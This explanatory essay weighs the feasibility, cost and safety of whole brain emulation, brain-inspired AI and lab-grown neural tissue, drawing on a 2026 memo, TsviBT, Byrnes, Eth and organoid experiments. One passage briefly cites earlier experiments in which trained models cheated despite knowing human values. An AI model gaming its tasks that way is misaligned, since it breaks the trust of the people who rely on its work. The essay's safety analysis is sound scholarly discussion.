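Schons expects a good emulation of an insect or larval fish within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, his optimistic estimate is a mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He allows that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years and cost ten times as much. The Allen Institute also expects human emulation to take a few decades, but one of its scientists worked on the same report, so this is not independent support. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data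 from many individuals, so even these dates are for a generic brain rather than a copy of a particular person.

The memo also estimates that scanning a human brain would cost $100 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. If each microscope cost $2 million and lasted four years, the microscopes would cost $96 billion, close to the memo's estimate.

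Expansion microscopy could reduce this to about $4 billion, but only with equipment that nobody has put together. The best current method images about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year, so a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics exist, but their resolution is too low to trace every neuron. The memo assumes that engineers can combine the two and make imaging 56 times faster. About 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each could then image a brain in a year. Without this speedup, the microscopes would cost over $220 billion, and each extra round of staining for more proteins would multiply the cost again.

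Advanced AI could speed up the design and analysis, but the memo estimates that a human emulation would still take at least about a year after such AI arrives. Six months is possible only if everything works the first time. Neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain takes weeks. A careful team would also emulate a mouse before scanning a person, since it could not go back if it later found that the scan had missed an important protein. Schons is less hopeful about AI's help because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of them physical.

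The memo's estimate of computing needs starts with 170 trillion synapses. A program that updated each one 10,000 times a second would need about 200,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, and the program can leave a synapse alone until a signal reaches it. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must hold every synapse's state even while it is idle. At about 20 bytes per synapse, the total is 3.5 petabytes:

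**3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip ≈ 44,000 chips**

which the memo rounds to 40,000. Its lower figures assume that engineers can delete the weakest synapses. The memo takes from a forecast the figure of 40 million H100-equivalents for the world's AI chips at the end of 2026.

| Synapses deleted | Memory | Chips per emulation | Emulations on all 40 million chips | Emulations on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
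| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| A moderate share | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Most | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40 |

Nobody has tested how many synapses a brain model can lose and still behave like the original. H100-equivalents are also an awkward unit for counting chips here, because they measure computing speed and the emulation needs memory. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a newer chip with 288 gigabytes. About 7,000 of those would hold 2 petabytes.

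A much larger uncertainty is whether engineers could train a smaller program to imitate the emulation. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough for the brain's cognitive work, which about ten H100s could supply. If a compressed copy needed only ten chips, the world's stock could run four million copies instead of 2,000. According to the memo, compression probably would not preserve how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months, but that might not matter to a business that only wanted a day's work from each copy.

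Without compression, emulations would be a poor source of labor. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, about 200 times the cost of a senior office worker. An emulation might run at five times human speed, but not much faster, because all its chips have to exchange signals after each tenth of a millisecond of brain time. Trained models would do most work far more cheaply.

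This also weakens the case for developing emulation as a safeguard. The usual proposal is to copy trusted people so that they can help control more powerful AI. Since emulation would probably arrive after advanced AI, the memo argues that this could help only if governments paused AI development and the pause lasted long enough. It gives a 1% chance that the world pauses and emulations turn out to be useful, and supposes that having them in time would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by about nine days, which adds perhaps 0.3% to the chance that it arrives before the pause ends. The total benefit is

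**0.01 × 0.003 × 0.10 = 0.000003**

or 0.0003 percentage points of risk. These inputs are guesses, and the language model Claude wrote most of the memo's appendices, where the detailed calculations are. A reader who gave a long pause a 20% chance would find emulation research much more valuable. The conclusion that people will not emulate a human before advanced AI arrives is sturdier, because it would survive large errors in the cost of chips or microscopes.

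### Would an emulation have human values?

Supporters of emulation argue that it is a safer route because the copy would already have human values, so nobody would have to specify them. Schons began his research partly for this reason but has become less certain, given how fast AI is developing.

The argument depends on copying a particular person well. A generic brain assembled from many people's data might have typical human drives, but its judgment couldn't be traced to any one person. An accurate copy of one person is safer only if that person is trustworthy, which is why earlier writers wanted to vet the first volunteer. But even careful vetting tests people under ordinary conditions, and nobody has seen how a decent person behaves after losing their body and being copied a thousand times.

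Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* debated how badly an imperfect copy of a brain would malfunction. One was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and brains evolved to work in noisier conditions than computers. Another replied that this kind of damage is mostly random, whereas a missing chemical process would affect the entire brain in the same direction. They gave the example of LSD, which can transform a person's experience with only about ten molecules per synapse.

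A simple calculation supports the reply. Suppose a neuron adds up 2,000 equal inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 10%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 10% ÷ √2,000, or 0.2%. But if every input is 10% too strong, the total is also 10% too high. Emulators could catch some shared errors, as the optimist pointed out, by comparing small groups of simulated neurons with real ones in a dish, but they would miss errors that appear only in a whole brain or after months of learning.

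A badly damaged emulation might be unable to plan, and so do little harm. An emulation is more dangerous if it keeps its abilities but its conscience or emotional control changes. Tests on emulated animals would show whether an emulation can learn, but not whether a human emulation would remain honest. A human emulation could also pass every test in its first week and change later.

Owners might also change an emulation deliberately. They could run many altered versions, keep the most obedient or hardworking, and copy those. After enough rounds, the result could have little in common with the person who agreed to the scan. Attempts to make an emulation superhumanly intelligent would raise the same problem, because they would change the brain far more than a drug does.

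### Understanding and speed

People have a lifetime of experience with other people, so a faithful emulation would be easier to predict in ordinary situations than a new kind of AI. But Bostrom's worry about copied exam answers also applies here, since engineers could record every simulated neuron and still not know what the activity meant. Researchers have spent years testing trained models and building tools to read their internal states, while the equivalent work on emulations has not started.

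Whether emulation would develop slowly depends on which of the technologies it needs arrives last. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg (2013) conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes early, while computers are slow, because its effects would then grow gradually as hardware improved. If scanning or neuroscience is the last obstacle, emulation could arrive when the world already has huge numbers of chips. By the memo's figures, at most 2,000 copies of a working emulation could run in 2026, but two million could run on the first day if emulation came after the stock of chips had grown a thousandfold.

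The evidence from the fly and human simulations suggests this more dangerous order. Schons identifies biological data as the main bottleneck, and the AI industry is already buying chips for other reasons. Spending on scanning and learning rules could therefore make emulation safer by bringing it forward. However, the memo's estimate that $100 million would bring it forward by nine days suggests that modest budgets would have little effect.

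Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be available when the first model worked, so society would get a varied group of emulations rather than copies of one person.

Because scanning requires slow physical work, governments could notice a project early and regulate it. By the memo's estimate, a one-year scan would employ 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak, and the world currently produces only a few hundred suitable microscopes a year. This advantage mostly disappears once a scan exists, because the file can be copied without microscopes.

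### Copies and power

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of a world with many emulations. Hanson assumes that emulations arrive before other advanced AI and become cheap. In his scenario, employers make many copies of a few hundred of the most productive people, competition pushes wages down toward the cost of running the hardware, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living from work and depend on what they own.

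Hanson's typical emulation runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human, compared with five times in the memo. The economy he describes would never start if emulations cost $40,000 an hour. If each could be compressed to run on ten chips, an hour would cost $20, less than many workers earn. Much of the disagreement is therefore about compression and future hardware rather than economics.

Copying would also concentrate power. A ruler normally depends on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders. Someone with enough chips could fill these jobs with copies of one loyal person, and if that person would obey an order, nearly all the copies would too, at least at first. The copies would also have the same blind spots, as copies of a trained model do.

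Eckersley and Sandberg think the risks of emulation depend heavily on computer security. If owners can reliably protect their machines, emulation is comparatively safe, and open research makes it safer by preventing a monopoly. But if attackers can easily steal computing power, open research could let them run large numbers of copies on other people's machines.

The size of an emulation would make it harder to steal and use. Stealing a 2-petabyte file over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 18 days, compared with about 13 minutes for a one-terabyte trained model. The thief would then need thousands of linked chips to run the emulation at full speed. Compression would remove both obstacles, so security plans should not rely on them for long.

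### The treatment of emulated people

If emulations can have experiences, building them could harm people even if no emulation escaped or seized power. Volunteers would have to die or already be dead, and the first copies might wake up confused, in pain or unable to communicate. Engineers would want to fix any fault they found and run the model again, and each attempt could create another damaged mind. Emulating mice first would reduce the danger to people but shift some of it to animals.

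Today's fly models do not seem to raise this problem. When people online feared that a virtual fly was being tortured, Mineault said flatly that the simulated brains are not conscious. The case for consciousness would be much stronger for a faithful human emulation, because it would reproduce the processes that presumably make the original person conscious.

Some abuses would be possible only with emulated people. An owner could repeatedly restore a copy to the same rested morning and work it to exhaustion. The copy would remember none of this and could not complain. Hanson describes a milder version, in which short-lived copies do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Compressing an emulation could also be cruel, since engineers might have to run a person through years of experience to collect enough training data.

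Even if a volunteer agreed before the scan to have 1,000 copies made, each copy would wake up with its own future at stake and might want to withdraw. Honoring such requests would require laws that treat the copy as a person rather than property, and a way for it to reach someone outside the company that runs it. The computing power needed would limit the number of victims at first. In the memo's central case, 1% of the world's chips could run about 20 emulated people, compared with 40,000 if compression worked.

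## Brain-inspired AI and partial brain emulation

A project that fails to emulate a person's brain could still produce software that learns or perceives partly as a brain does. Bostrom worried about this more than about emulation itself. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he predicted that work on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude copy of a person. If he is right, people who pursue emulation for safety could end up with something less safe than what they were trying to avoid.

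### The J-shaped curve

The brain's structure is messy because evolution did not select for one that people could easily understand. An AI that borrows this structure would inherit some of the mess, so developers would find it harder to give the AI goals of their choosing than if they had designed it from first principles. A whole brain emulation would be at least as messy, but it would have the compassion and other values of the person scanned. Bostrom considers brain-inspired AI the worst of the three approaches because it would be messy and lack those human values.

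*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) graphs this argument by plotting an AI's expected safety against its similarity to a human brain. One line slopes steadily down because more brain-like systems are messier and harder to align. A second curve rises steeply at the far right because only a system very similar to a brain contains human values. Adding the two gives a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety falls from AI built from scratch to a low point at brain-inspired AI, then climbs to its highest level at emulation.

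Eth gives no equation, but a simple one has the same shape:

**S = 1 − 0.5x + xⁿ**

Here S is safety, x is similarity to the brain on a scale from 0 to 1, and n sets how late human values appear as similarity increases. If n is 8, safety is lowest at a similarity of 0.67, and a brain-like system is safer than one built from scratch only above 0.91. If n is 2, safety is lowest at 0.25 and returns to the from-scratch level at 0.5. If n is 1, there is no dip. The numbers are invented, but in this model safety dips only if human values appear later than the messiness does.

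The downward line is based on the assumption that an AI unlike a brain is orderly and that brain-like features make it less orderly. Researchers could test this by building equally capable networks with different amounts of brain-like design, planting a hidden flaw in each, and comparing how often other researchers find and remove it.

The rising curve assumes that a copy needs more detail to have human values than to be useful. *Superintelligence 27*, a later installment from the group that read Bostrom's book, lists this among Bostrom's doubts about emulation, along with the objection that humans often aren't very nice. Some people are capable without being kind. Marblestone and Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* gives the example of a sociopath who can pass as cooperative without caring about anyone. Emulated animals would provide a better test. Researchers could gradually degrade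 a mouse emulation and see whether it stops caring for its pups before it stops solving mazes. If both abilities failed together, partial copies would be mostly useless rather than dangerous.

A single axis for similarity also doesn't show which parts of the brain an AI resembles. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, divides the brain into parts that run large learning algorithms, such as the cortex, and parts that do other things, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks these other parts contain the innate drives behind human social behavior. An AI with a brain-like cortex and no social drives could be as similar to a brain overall as an AI with social drives and an ordinary trained network. The curve would then give both the same score, though the first would probably be far more dangerous.

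### Where trained models fit

Trained language models fit the curve badly. Developers design the training, but nobody writes the algorithms the finished model uses, so the model is messy even though it isn't much like a brain. The left end of the curve should therefore start lower than Eth drew it. Adding a brain-like feature to a model that nobody fully understands also loses less clarity than adding one to a program worked out from first principles.

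Eth asked how programmers could ever specify values such as fairness or happiness. Trained models learn a great deal about both from human writing, but knowing what people value doesn't make a model care about it, as the cheating experiments described earlier suggest. Still, a language model can imitate people fairly well while working very differently from them, so it belongs near the left of the graph if similarity is judged by mechanism, and somewhere in the dip if it is judged by behavior.

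The curve therefore can't show whether brain-inspired AI would be more dangerous than the trained models of 2026, which depends on what developers borrow from the brain. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to use brain principles to build models that need much less power. Such models would let developers run more copies, but would not necessarily be harder to align. A new learning algorithm could be a bigger change, because it might give models abilities that existing safety tests do not cover.

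### The case that emulation research is harmful by default

LessWrong user TsviBT (2026) makes the most detailed argument about partial results in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. TsviBT thinks a true human emulation would be very helpful, because it could make itself more intelligent and then prevent other AI from killing everyone, but objects to the research because of what researchers would discover on the way.

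TsviBT defines a partial brain emulation as anything that reproduces some aspect of what makes human brains powerful. It need not speak or think, so a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron would qualify. Partial emulations will come before whole ones because some parts of the brain are much easier to reach, record or simulate than others. Science rarely jumps straight to a complete result, though one can imagine a scanner that produces no data for the first 95% of its development and then captures a complete brain. Since a whole emulation would be powerful, a project that comes close to one has probably already made something fairly powerful.

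AI developers could then take these pieces. Suppose a careful team emulates a mouse brain as a step toward emulating a human one. Another team could copy the emulated cortex, enlarge it many times and train it on any task. A team that knew the methods wouldn't even need the mouse emulation. The methods could spread when staff change jobs, and knowing that something is possible helps others repeat it. TsviBT points out that a neuroscientist at Flourish already wants to gather brain data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

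Machine learning makes the problem worse. Researchers can't record most of the neurons in a human brain, so they will be tempted to train a network to fill the gaps. But it is much easier to train a network to be useful than to be human. TsviBT imagines a copy that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because its learning rules are effective but not human. Each trained part makes the copy more capable but weakens the reason for trusting it. AI companies would also learn from the method how to turn pieces of a brain into better products.

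TsviBT concludes that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would be quite bad, and that the benefit comes only with almost complete success. This resembles Eth's curve, except that the horizontal axis is the progress of a research program. Even if a half-finished emulation were itself harmless, the program could still do damage if someone else used its findings.

A small calculation shows how demanding this is. Let q be the chance that a program finishes, B the benefit if it does, and H the harm from leaks along the way. The program is worthwhile only if

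**q × B > H**

With a 2% chance of finishing, the benefit has to be more than 50 times the harm.

TsviBT considers several ways to avoid leaks and rejects them. A team could work in secret, but it would have to hide a huge scientific effort for many years. It could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but every realistic plan saves work by understanding something, and tools that copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. It could leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn, but TsviBT doubts that the result would be much more useful than a language model.

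TsviBT would reconsider this conclusion if emulation turned out to be fairly easy, if a copy without learning were both easy and useful, or if partial emulations were harder for AI developers to exploit than they seem. A race to finish an emulation might also make sense if another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet built a dangerous AI, because less would be left to leak. TsviBT is not a neuroscientist and formed many of these opinions recently.

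The weakest step in the argument is from "powerful" to "useful to AI developers". An emulated piece of the brain adds danger only if it does something better than trained models already can. One commenter on the essay argued that leaks hardly matter, because a complete government ban on AI research would remove the problem, and without a ban AI companies will build superintelligence anyway. TsviBT replied that people want emulations because brains can do things AI can't, and that a successful project would put those abilities into a computer. The reply is good but incomplete, since someone might want an emulation for its values rather than its abilities.

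Trained models may still lack something that brains have. Byrnes wrote in a 2023 post that he expected language models to level off before they transformed the world, and the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* lists brain-inspired approaches as perhaps the most plausible route to AGI. Progress in 2026 makes a plateau look much less likely. But Genewein and colleagues identified the ability to keep learning after release as one of the missing pieces, and the brain's slow learning rules provide that ability.

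A ban on AI research would not necessarily make leaks harmless either, and they might matter most during a pause. Developers who could not train larger models would have more reason to look for better algorithms, and TsviBT calls emulation research a covert form of research on such algorithms. Yet a long pause is also when emulation is most likely to arrive in time to help, so the case for funding it is strongest when leaks might do the most harm.

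### How much emulation research speeds up AI

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is the only one of these works that quantifies the harm. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner.

The calculation multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the project's share of relevant neuroscience. To estimate the first factor, the memo classifies 20 major advances in machine learning. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images, and neither is recent. Five others have a weak connection to neuroscience and 13 have none, including the transformer design behind language models. The memo's average estimate for this factor is 3%, although the most likely value is zero.

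For the second factor, the world spends perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion a year on neuroscience that deals with how the brain computes, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's total. The result is

**0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days**

The estimate doesn't depend on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives later, neuroscience has more AI progress to contribute to, but the $100 million is a proportionally smaller share of all the spending before then. With lower and higher inputs, the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

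TsviBT agrees that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but thinks this is because people have understood so little about the brain. If so, neuroscience's average past effect on AI is a poor guide to the effect of a successful emulation project. Such a project would also target the brain's learning rules more directly than ordinary neuroscience does. If spending $100 million had even a 1% chance of revealing a rule that brought advanced AI forward by five years, it would bring advanced AI forward by an average of 18 days.

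By the memo's figures, a modest project would do little harm, but losing even 0.8 days may outweigh the benefit. As described earlier, the memo estimates that the same $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.0003 percentage points. If an extra year to prepare for advanced AI would reduce that risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, losing 0.8 days would raise the risk by more than emulation would lower it.

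### The case for studying the brain anyway

Byrnes mostly agrees with TsviBT about projects that aim at a complete emulation. He disagrees about wiring maps, which he thinks would help alignment much more than they would help build more capable AI.

Byrnes argues that a map of the cortex mainly shows what an animal has already learned, just as a trained model's weights reveal little about how it was trained. Researchers have also published an enormous number of papers on the cortex, so another map would add little. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain many specialized circuits. Scientists have studied the ones that control hunger, because of obesity, but have neglected most of the others.

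In the comments on TsviBT's essay, Byrnes estimates that there are a few thousand such groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing them all would take centuries. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each group does.

Byrnes fears that engineers will learn how the cortex works before anyone knows how the brain produces compassion. They would then have a powerful learning system without knowing how to make it care about people. He thinks the field is headed this way because most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning parts of the brain.

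Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to produce such maps for the brains of a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. The species have very different social lives. Prairie voles are monogamous, for example, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. Circuits that differ between them might explain how brains reward social behavior.

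Building a safe AI from those circuits would take much more work. Byrnes himself worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, let alone voles. Engineers would also have to translate a circuit that responds to smells and touch into a training signal for software, and then check that the software had not learned to maximize that signal in unintended ways.

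In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) evaluate eight ways that neuroscience might make AI safer, from detailed brain simulations to borrowing neuroscientists' methods for reading the inside of a trained model. Some are meant to help AI cope with unfamiliar situations, and others to help it understand what people want or to help people check what it is doing. Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that improve safety without making AI drastically more capable.

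They also reject copying a whole human mind, because humans wage war, favor their own groups and misjudge evidence. They would rather copy selected traits, such as reliable perception and the capacity to cooperate. Eth's graph treats all similarities alike, which makes this look like a plan to build the most dangerous kind of system. But an AI that perceives the world more reliably could be safer even if it had no human values.

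However, many of these traits are also abilities. A robot that recognizes objects in bad light is less likely to injure someone, but it can also do more jobs, and its maker will want to sell it for both reasons. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that some attempts to copy the brain could increase risk. Their preference for safety over ability is sensible, but people will often disagree about which one a method improves more.

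### Facts and values in the dispute

TsviBT and Byrnes discussed their views at length in the comments on the essay. Byrnes suggested that their main disagreement might be whether to prioritize delaying advanced AI as long as possible or trying to solve alignment. They both want to do both, but Byrnes would accept a small risk of speeding up AI in return for a good chance of learning something important about alignment, while TsviBT would accept very little risk.

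Much of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about the world rather than different values. TsviBT thinks treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay advanced AI considerably. Byrnes thinks a lasting halt would require governments to stop basic research everywhere, which he considers extremely unlikely. They also disagree about whether research on drives can succeed without revealing how intelligence works. TsviBT suspects that work safe enough to publish will miss the hardest parts of alignment.

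They also differ on how much to trust the argument that progress on safety justifies speeding up AI. People have often made this argument, and both think the results have been bad. TsviBT therefore starts with a strong presumption against any similar proposal, even a well-argued one. Byrnes wants to examine each case and says we should treat the harm of faster AI as "high but not infinite". More evidence about wiring maps would reduce their disagreement but might not end it.

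*Superintelligence 27* describes a clearer conflict of values. People who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to favor speed, because advanced technology might save some of them from dying of old age. People who give equal weight to future generations have more reason to wait if waiting makes extinction less likely. Neither Byrnes nor TsviBT relies on the first view, so this conflict doesn't explain their dispute, but it could divide the governments and donors who decide what to fund.

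### What funders can steer

Eth recommends speeding up protective technologies instead of slowing dangerous ones. Fewer people work on protection, so each additional person makes a bigger difference, and a campaign to slow research might persuade only the most careful scientists to stop. He suggests developing nanoscale neural probes, which could record activity inside living brain cells. He considers them almost essential for emulation but less important for brain-inspired AI.

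His argument depends on emulation and brain-inspired AI being such close rivals that a small push from the probes could put emulation ahead. They no longer look that close. Byrnes expects that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it will already know enough to build a brain-like AI without copying a person. The probes could also record how living synapses change, which is the information about learning that TsviBT most wants to keep from AI companies.

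Funders can choose between kinds of neuroscience more easily than they can stop the whole field. The table compares some of the options.

| Research | How it could help safety | What AI developers could take |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem | Explains how social drives work | Probably little about learning |
| Wiring of the cortex | Needed for emulation | Some clues about learning, many already public |
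| Learning rules of living synapses | Needed for an emulation that can learn | Possibly a new learning algorithm |
| Neuroscience methods for inspecting AI | Helps people check trained models | Help in finding and fixing a model's weaknesses |

The first and last rows look like the best investments. Marblestone and Payne propose mapping whole brains and publishing everything, so their project would also cover the second row. They list brain-inspired computing among the project's benefits, which is the kind of spillover TsviBT wants to prevent. A funder who accepted Byrnes's argument could ask the project to map and release the deep structures first. Withholding maps of the cortex might achieve less, since a detailed map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex is already public.

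Funding is easier to control than publication. Byrnes notes in the essay's comments that the United States once tried to restrict the export of an algorithm, and that the attempt failed in practice and in court. Recording thousands of living synapses takes expensive equipment and a grant, but a researcher who already has a new learning rule needs only a computer to test it on a small network. Funders therefore have more influence before the discovery than after it.

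Private investors limit even that influence. Flourish's $500 million is more than three times what Marblestone and Payne request for their entire program, and a public agency cannot stop a company from studying the brain's learning rules by declining to study them itself. If the company succeeds, its discovery will probably end up in a trained model, and developers will have to rely on much the same tests, monitors and release decisions as they do now.

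## Living neural tissue, engineered organisms and enhanced human minds

The three biological routes, which the forecasts described earlier leave out, carry very different risks. People are more likely to harm neurons in a dish than to be harmed by them. An engineered organism could spread widely without being intelligent, while an enhanced person would have ordinary human motives and more ability to act on them.

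### How neurons play Pong

Biologists usually take skin or blood cells from a donor, turn them into stem cells, and use chemicals or added genes to turn the stem cells into neurons. They grow the neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip covered with tiny metal electrodes. When a neuron fires, the nearest electrodes detect a small change in voltage. The electrodes can also send pulses that make neurons fire. The cells have no built-in code for a computer's signals, so the experimenters decide which pulses represent the outside world and which activity counts as a response.

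Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected cultures of this kind to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). They used neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells, with about a million cells on each chip, according to *Playing Brains*. Eight electrodes carried information about the ball, with the position of the active electrode showing its height and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, showing its distance. Activity in one area of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

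After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same short burst of pulses. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of random pulses and the ball restarted in a random direction. Using noise as a penalty came from the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should change their activity to avoid the noise, which they could do only by hitting the ball.

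The team ran 399 sessions, and in 239 of them the neurons received signals about the ball. In the others, a computer moved the paddle at random, the chip held only nutrient fluid, or living neurons moved the paddle without signals about the ball. Rallies became longer between the first five minutes and the last fifteen only when neurons received the signals. In a second experiment of 486 sessions, cultures that received signals about the ball but no feedback after hits and misses did not improve.

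The evidence for learning within a session is fairly good, but the learning was slight. The 239 sessions came from just 20 cultures, so they are not independent tests. The human neurons started out worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. Their average rally still ended up longer than in every control group, but they did not produce significantly more rallies of over three hits than the chips with no cells. There was also no reliable learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each time.

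Most of the controversy was about the word "sentience". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty researchers objected to the claim that the neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behavior. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used the word in a technical sense, which their original paper defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions". A thermostat meets that definition, so the experiment is not evidence that the neurons felt anything. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

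### Speech and Braille

In the speech experiment mentioned earlier, Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) used an organoid in a system called Brainoware. They sent the organoid 240 recordings of eight speakers as patterns of electrical pulses, and a simple trained program identified the speaker from the organoid's response. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review, reports that accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A drug that blocks changes in synapses prevented the improvement, which suggests that the tissue itself had changed.

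Brainoware identified voices and did not transcribe words, although news reports called this speech recognition. The program on the computer also made the final decision, so 78% does not measure what the organoid could do alone. The most useful comparison is with the same program run directly on the recordings, because the organoid contributes only if accuracy is lower without it. According to the review, flat, rigid electrodes reach only the neurons on an organoid's surface, so most of the tissue has no direct connection to the computer.

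*Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) applied a similar method to signals from a touch sensor. A single organoid identified Braille letters with an average accuracy of 61%. Combining the responses of three organoids raised this to 83%, the figure McRae (2026) reports in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*. The experiment shows that organoids respond differently to different letters and that a program can detect these differences. The organoids received no feedback on their answers, so the result is not evidence that they learned to read.

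### Why organoids stay small

SciTechDaily reports that a typical organoid from Thomas Hartung's laboratory has about 50,000 cells, a size it compares to a fruit fly's nervous system. The fly map described earlier contains more than three times that many neurons. Matching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would require connecting about 1.7 million organoids.

Growing one large organoid does not work because organoids have no blood supply. Oxygen has to seep in from the surrounding fluid, and the outer cells use it up before it reaches the center. For a ball of tissue, the largest radius that keeps every cell alive is

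**R = √(6DC / M)**

where D is how easily oxygen diffuses through the tissue, C is its concentration at the surface, and M is how fast the cells use it. In ordinary culture fluid, tissue that used oxygen as fast as an adult brain could have a radius of only about 0.3 millimeters. Organoids can reach about 4 millimeters across because young tissue uses less oxygen, but their centers often die. More oxygen helps less than one might expect, since quadrupling C only doubles R.

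*Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* reviews attempts to grow blood vessels inside organoids. Working vessels would remove the main limit on organoid size, although they would need a pump and a steady supply of nutrients. A larger organoid would still lack the organization of a brain. Researchers can join organoids that model different brain regions into an "assembloid", whose parts form connections with each other, but an assembloid is still far from a brain.

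Short lifespans are becoming less of an obstacle to computing with brain organoids. *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter* (Tangermann, 2026) describes organoids that scientists kept growing for five years. However, an organoid that survives that long may not compute reliably, and *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) lists both lifespan and reproducibility among the field's problems. No two organoids grow alike, so a method that works on one may need adjusting for the next.

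Talavera and Ulmann also discuss "mortal computing", in which the program and the hardware are inseparable. When a trained culture dies, everything it learned is lost, and nobody can copy its training to other dishes. This is a serious handicap for a business but a safety advantage, because a dangerous culture could not spread over the internet. Anyone could also stop it by switching off its incubator.

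### Neurons for sale, and the energy claim

Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the Pong experiment, is one of two companies leading the attempt to turn cultured neurons into computers. It sells a $35,000 machine called the CL1, which has run the video game Doom, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). In August 2026, a rack of 20 units began operating at the National University of Singapore. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports that a Melbourne facility runs another 120 and that each CL1 keeps its neurons alive for six months.

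Reports differ on the number of neurons. Nexithon Technologies gives about 200,000 per unit, while IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit. Even 16 million neurons is less than a quarter of the 68 million in one mouse brain.

FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents researchers remote access to organoids. Scientific American reports that it houses between 2,000 and 3,000 of them. The customers for such services are mostly scientists who want to experiment on neurons without growing them, according to Longreads' summary of a Wired article. Neurons can be useful for this purpose without computing anything better than a chip can.

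The companies' larger promise is to save electricity. FinalSpark contrasts the human brain's 20 watts with an estimate that silicon would need 10 megawatts to do the same work. When NUS Medicine (2026) announced the Singapore rack, it wrote that biological computing could use a fraction of the power of digital servers. Stan (2026) notes in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the announcement contained no energy figures, but Cortical Labs told her that each CL1 draws about 25 watts.

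A simple calculation shows why the comparison with the brain is misleading. A CL1 uses slightly more power than a human brain to run, at most, 800,000 neurons:

**25 watts ÷ 800,000 neurons ≈ 31 microwatts per neuron**

A brain uses about 0.00023 microwatts per neuron, so the CL1 uses over 130,000 times as much. Most of its power presumably goes to electronics and to keeping the cells warm and fed. At this rate, units holding 86 billion neurons would draw about 2.7 megawatts. If each unit has only 200,000 neurons, the total would be nearly 11 megawatts, slightly more than FinalSpark's figure for silicon.

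Larger cultures could share the same pumps and electronics, which would lower the power per neuron. But a fair test has to measure energy per completed task, and Nexithon Technologies found no published benchmark for the CL1. The cultures would compare badly on Pong, because a chip that draws under one watt can play the game perfectly.

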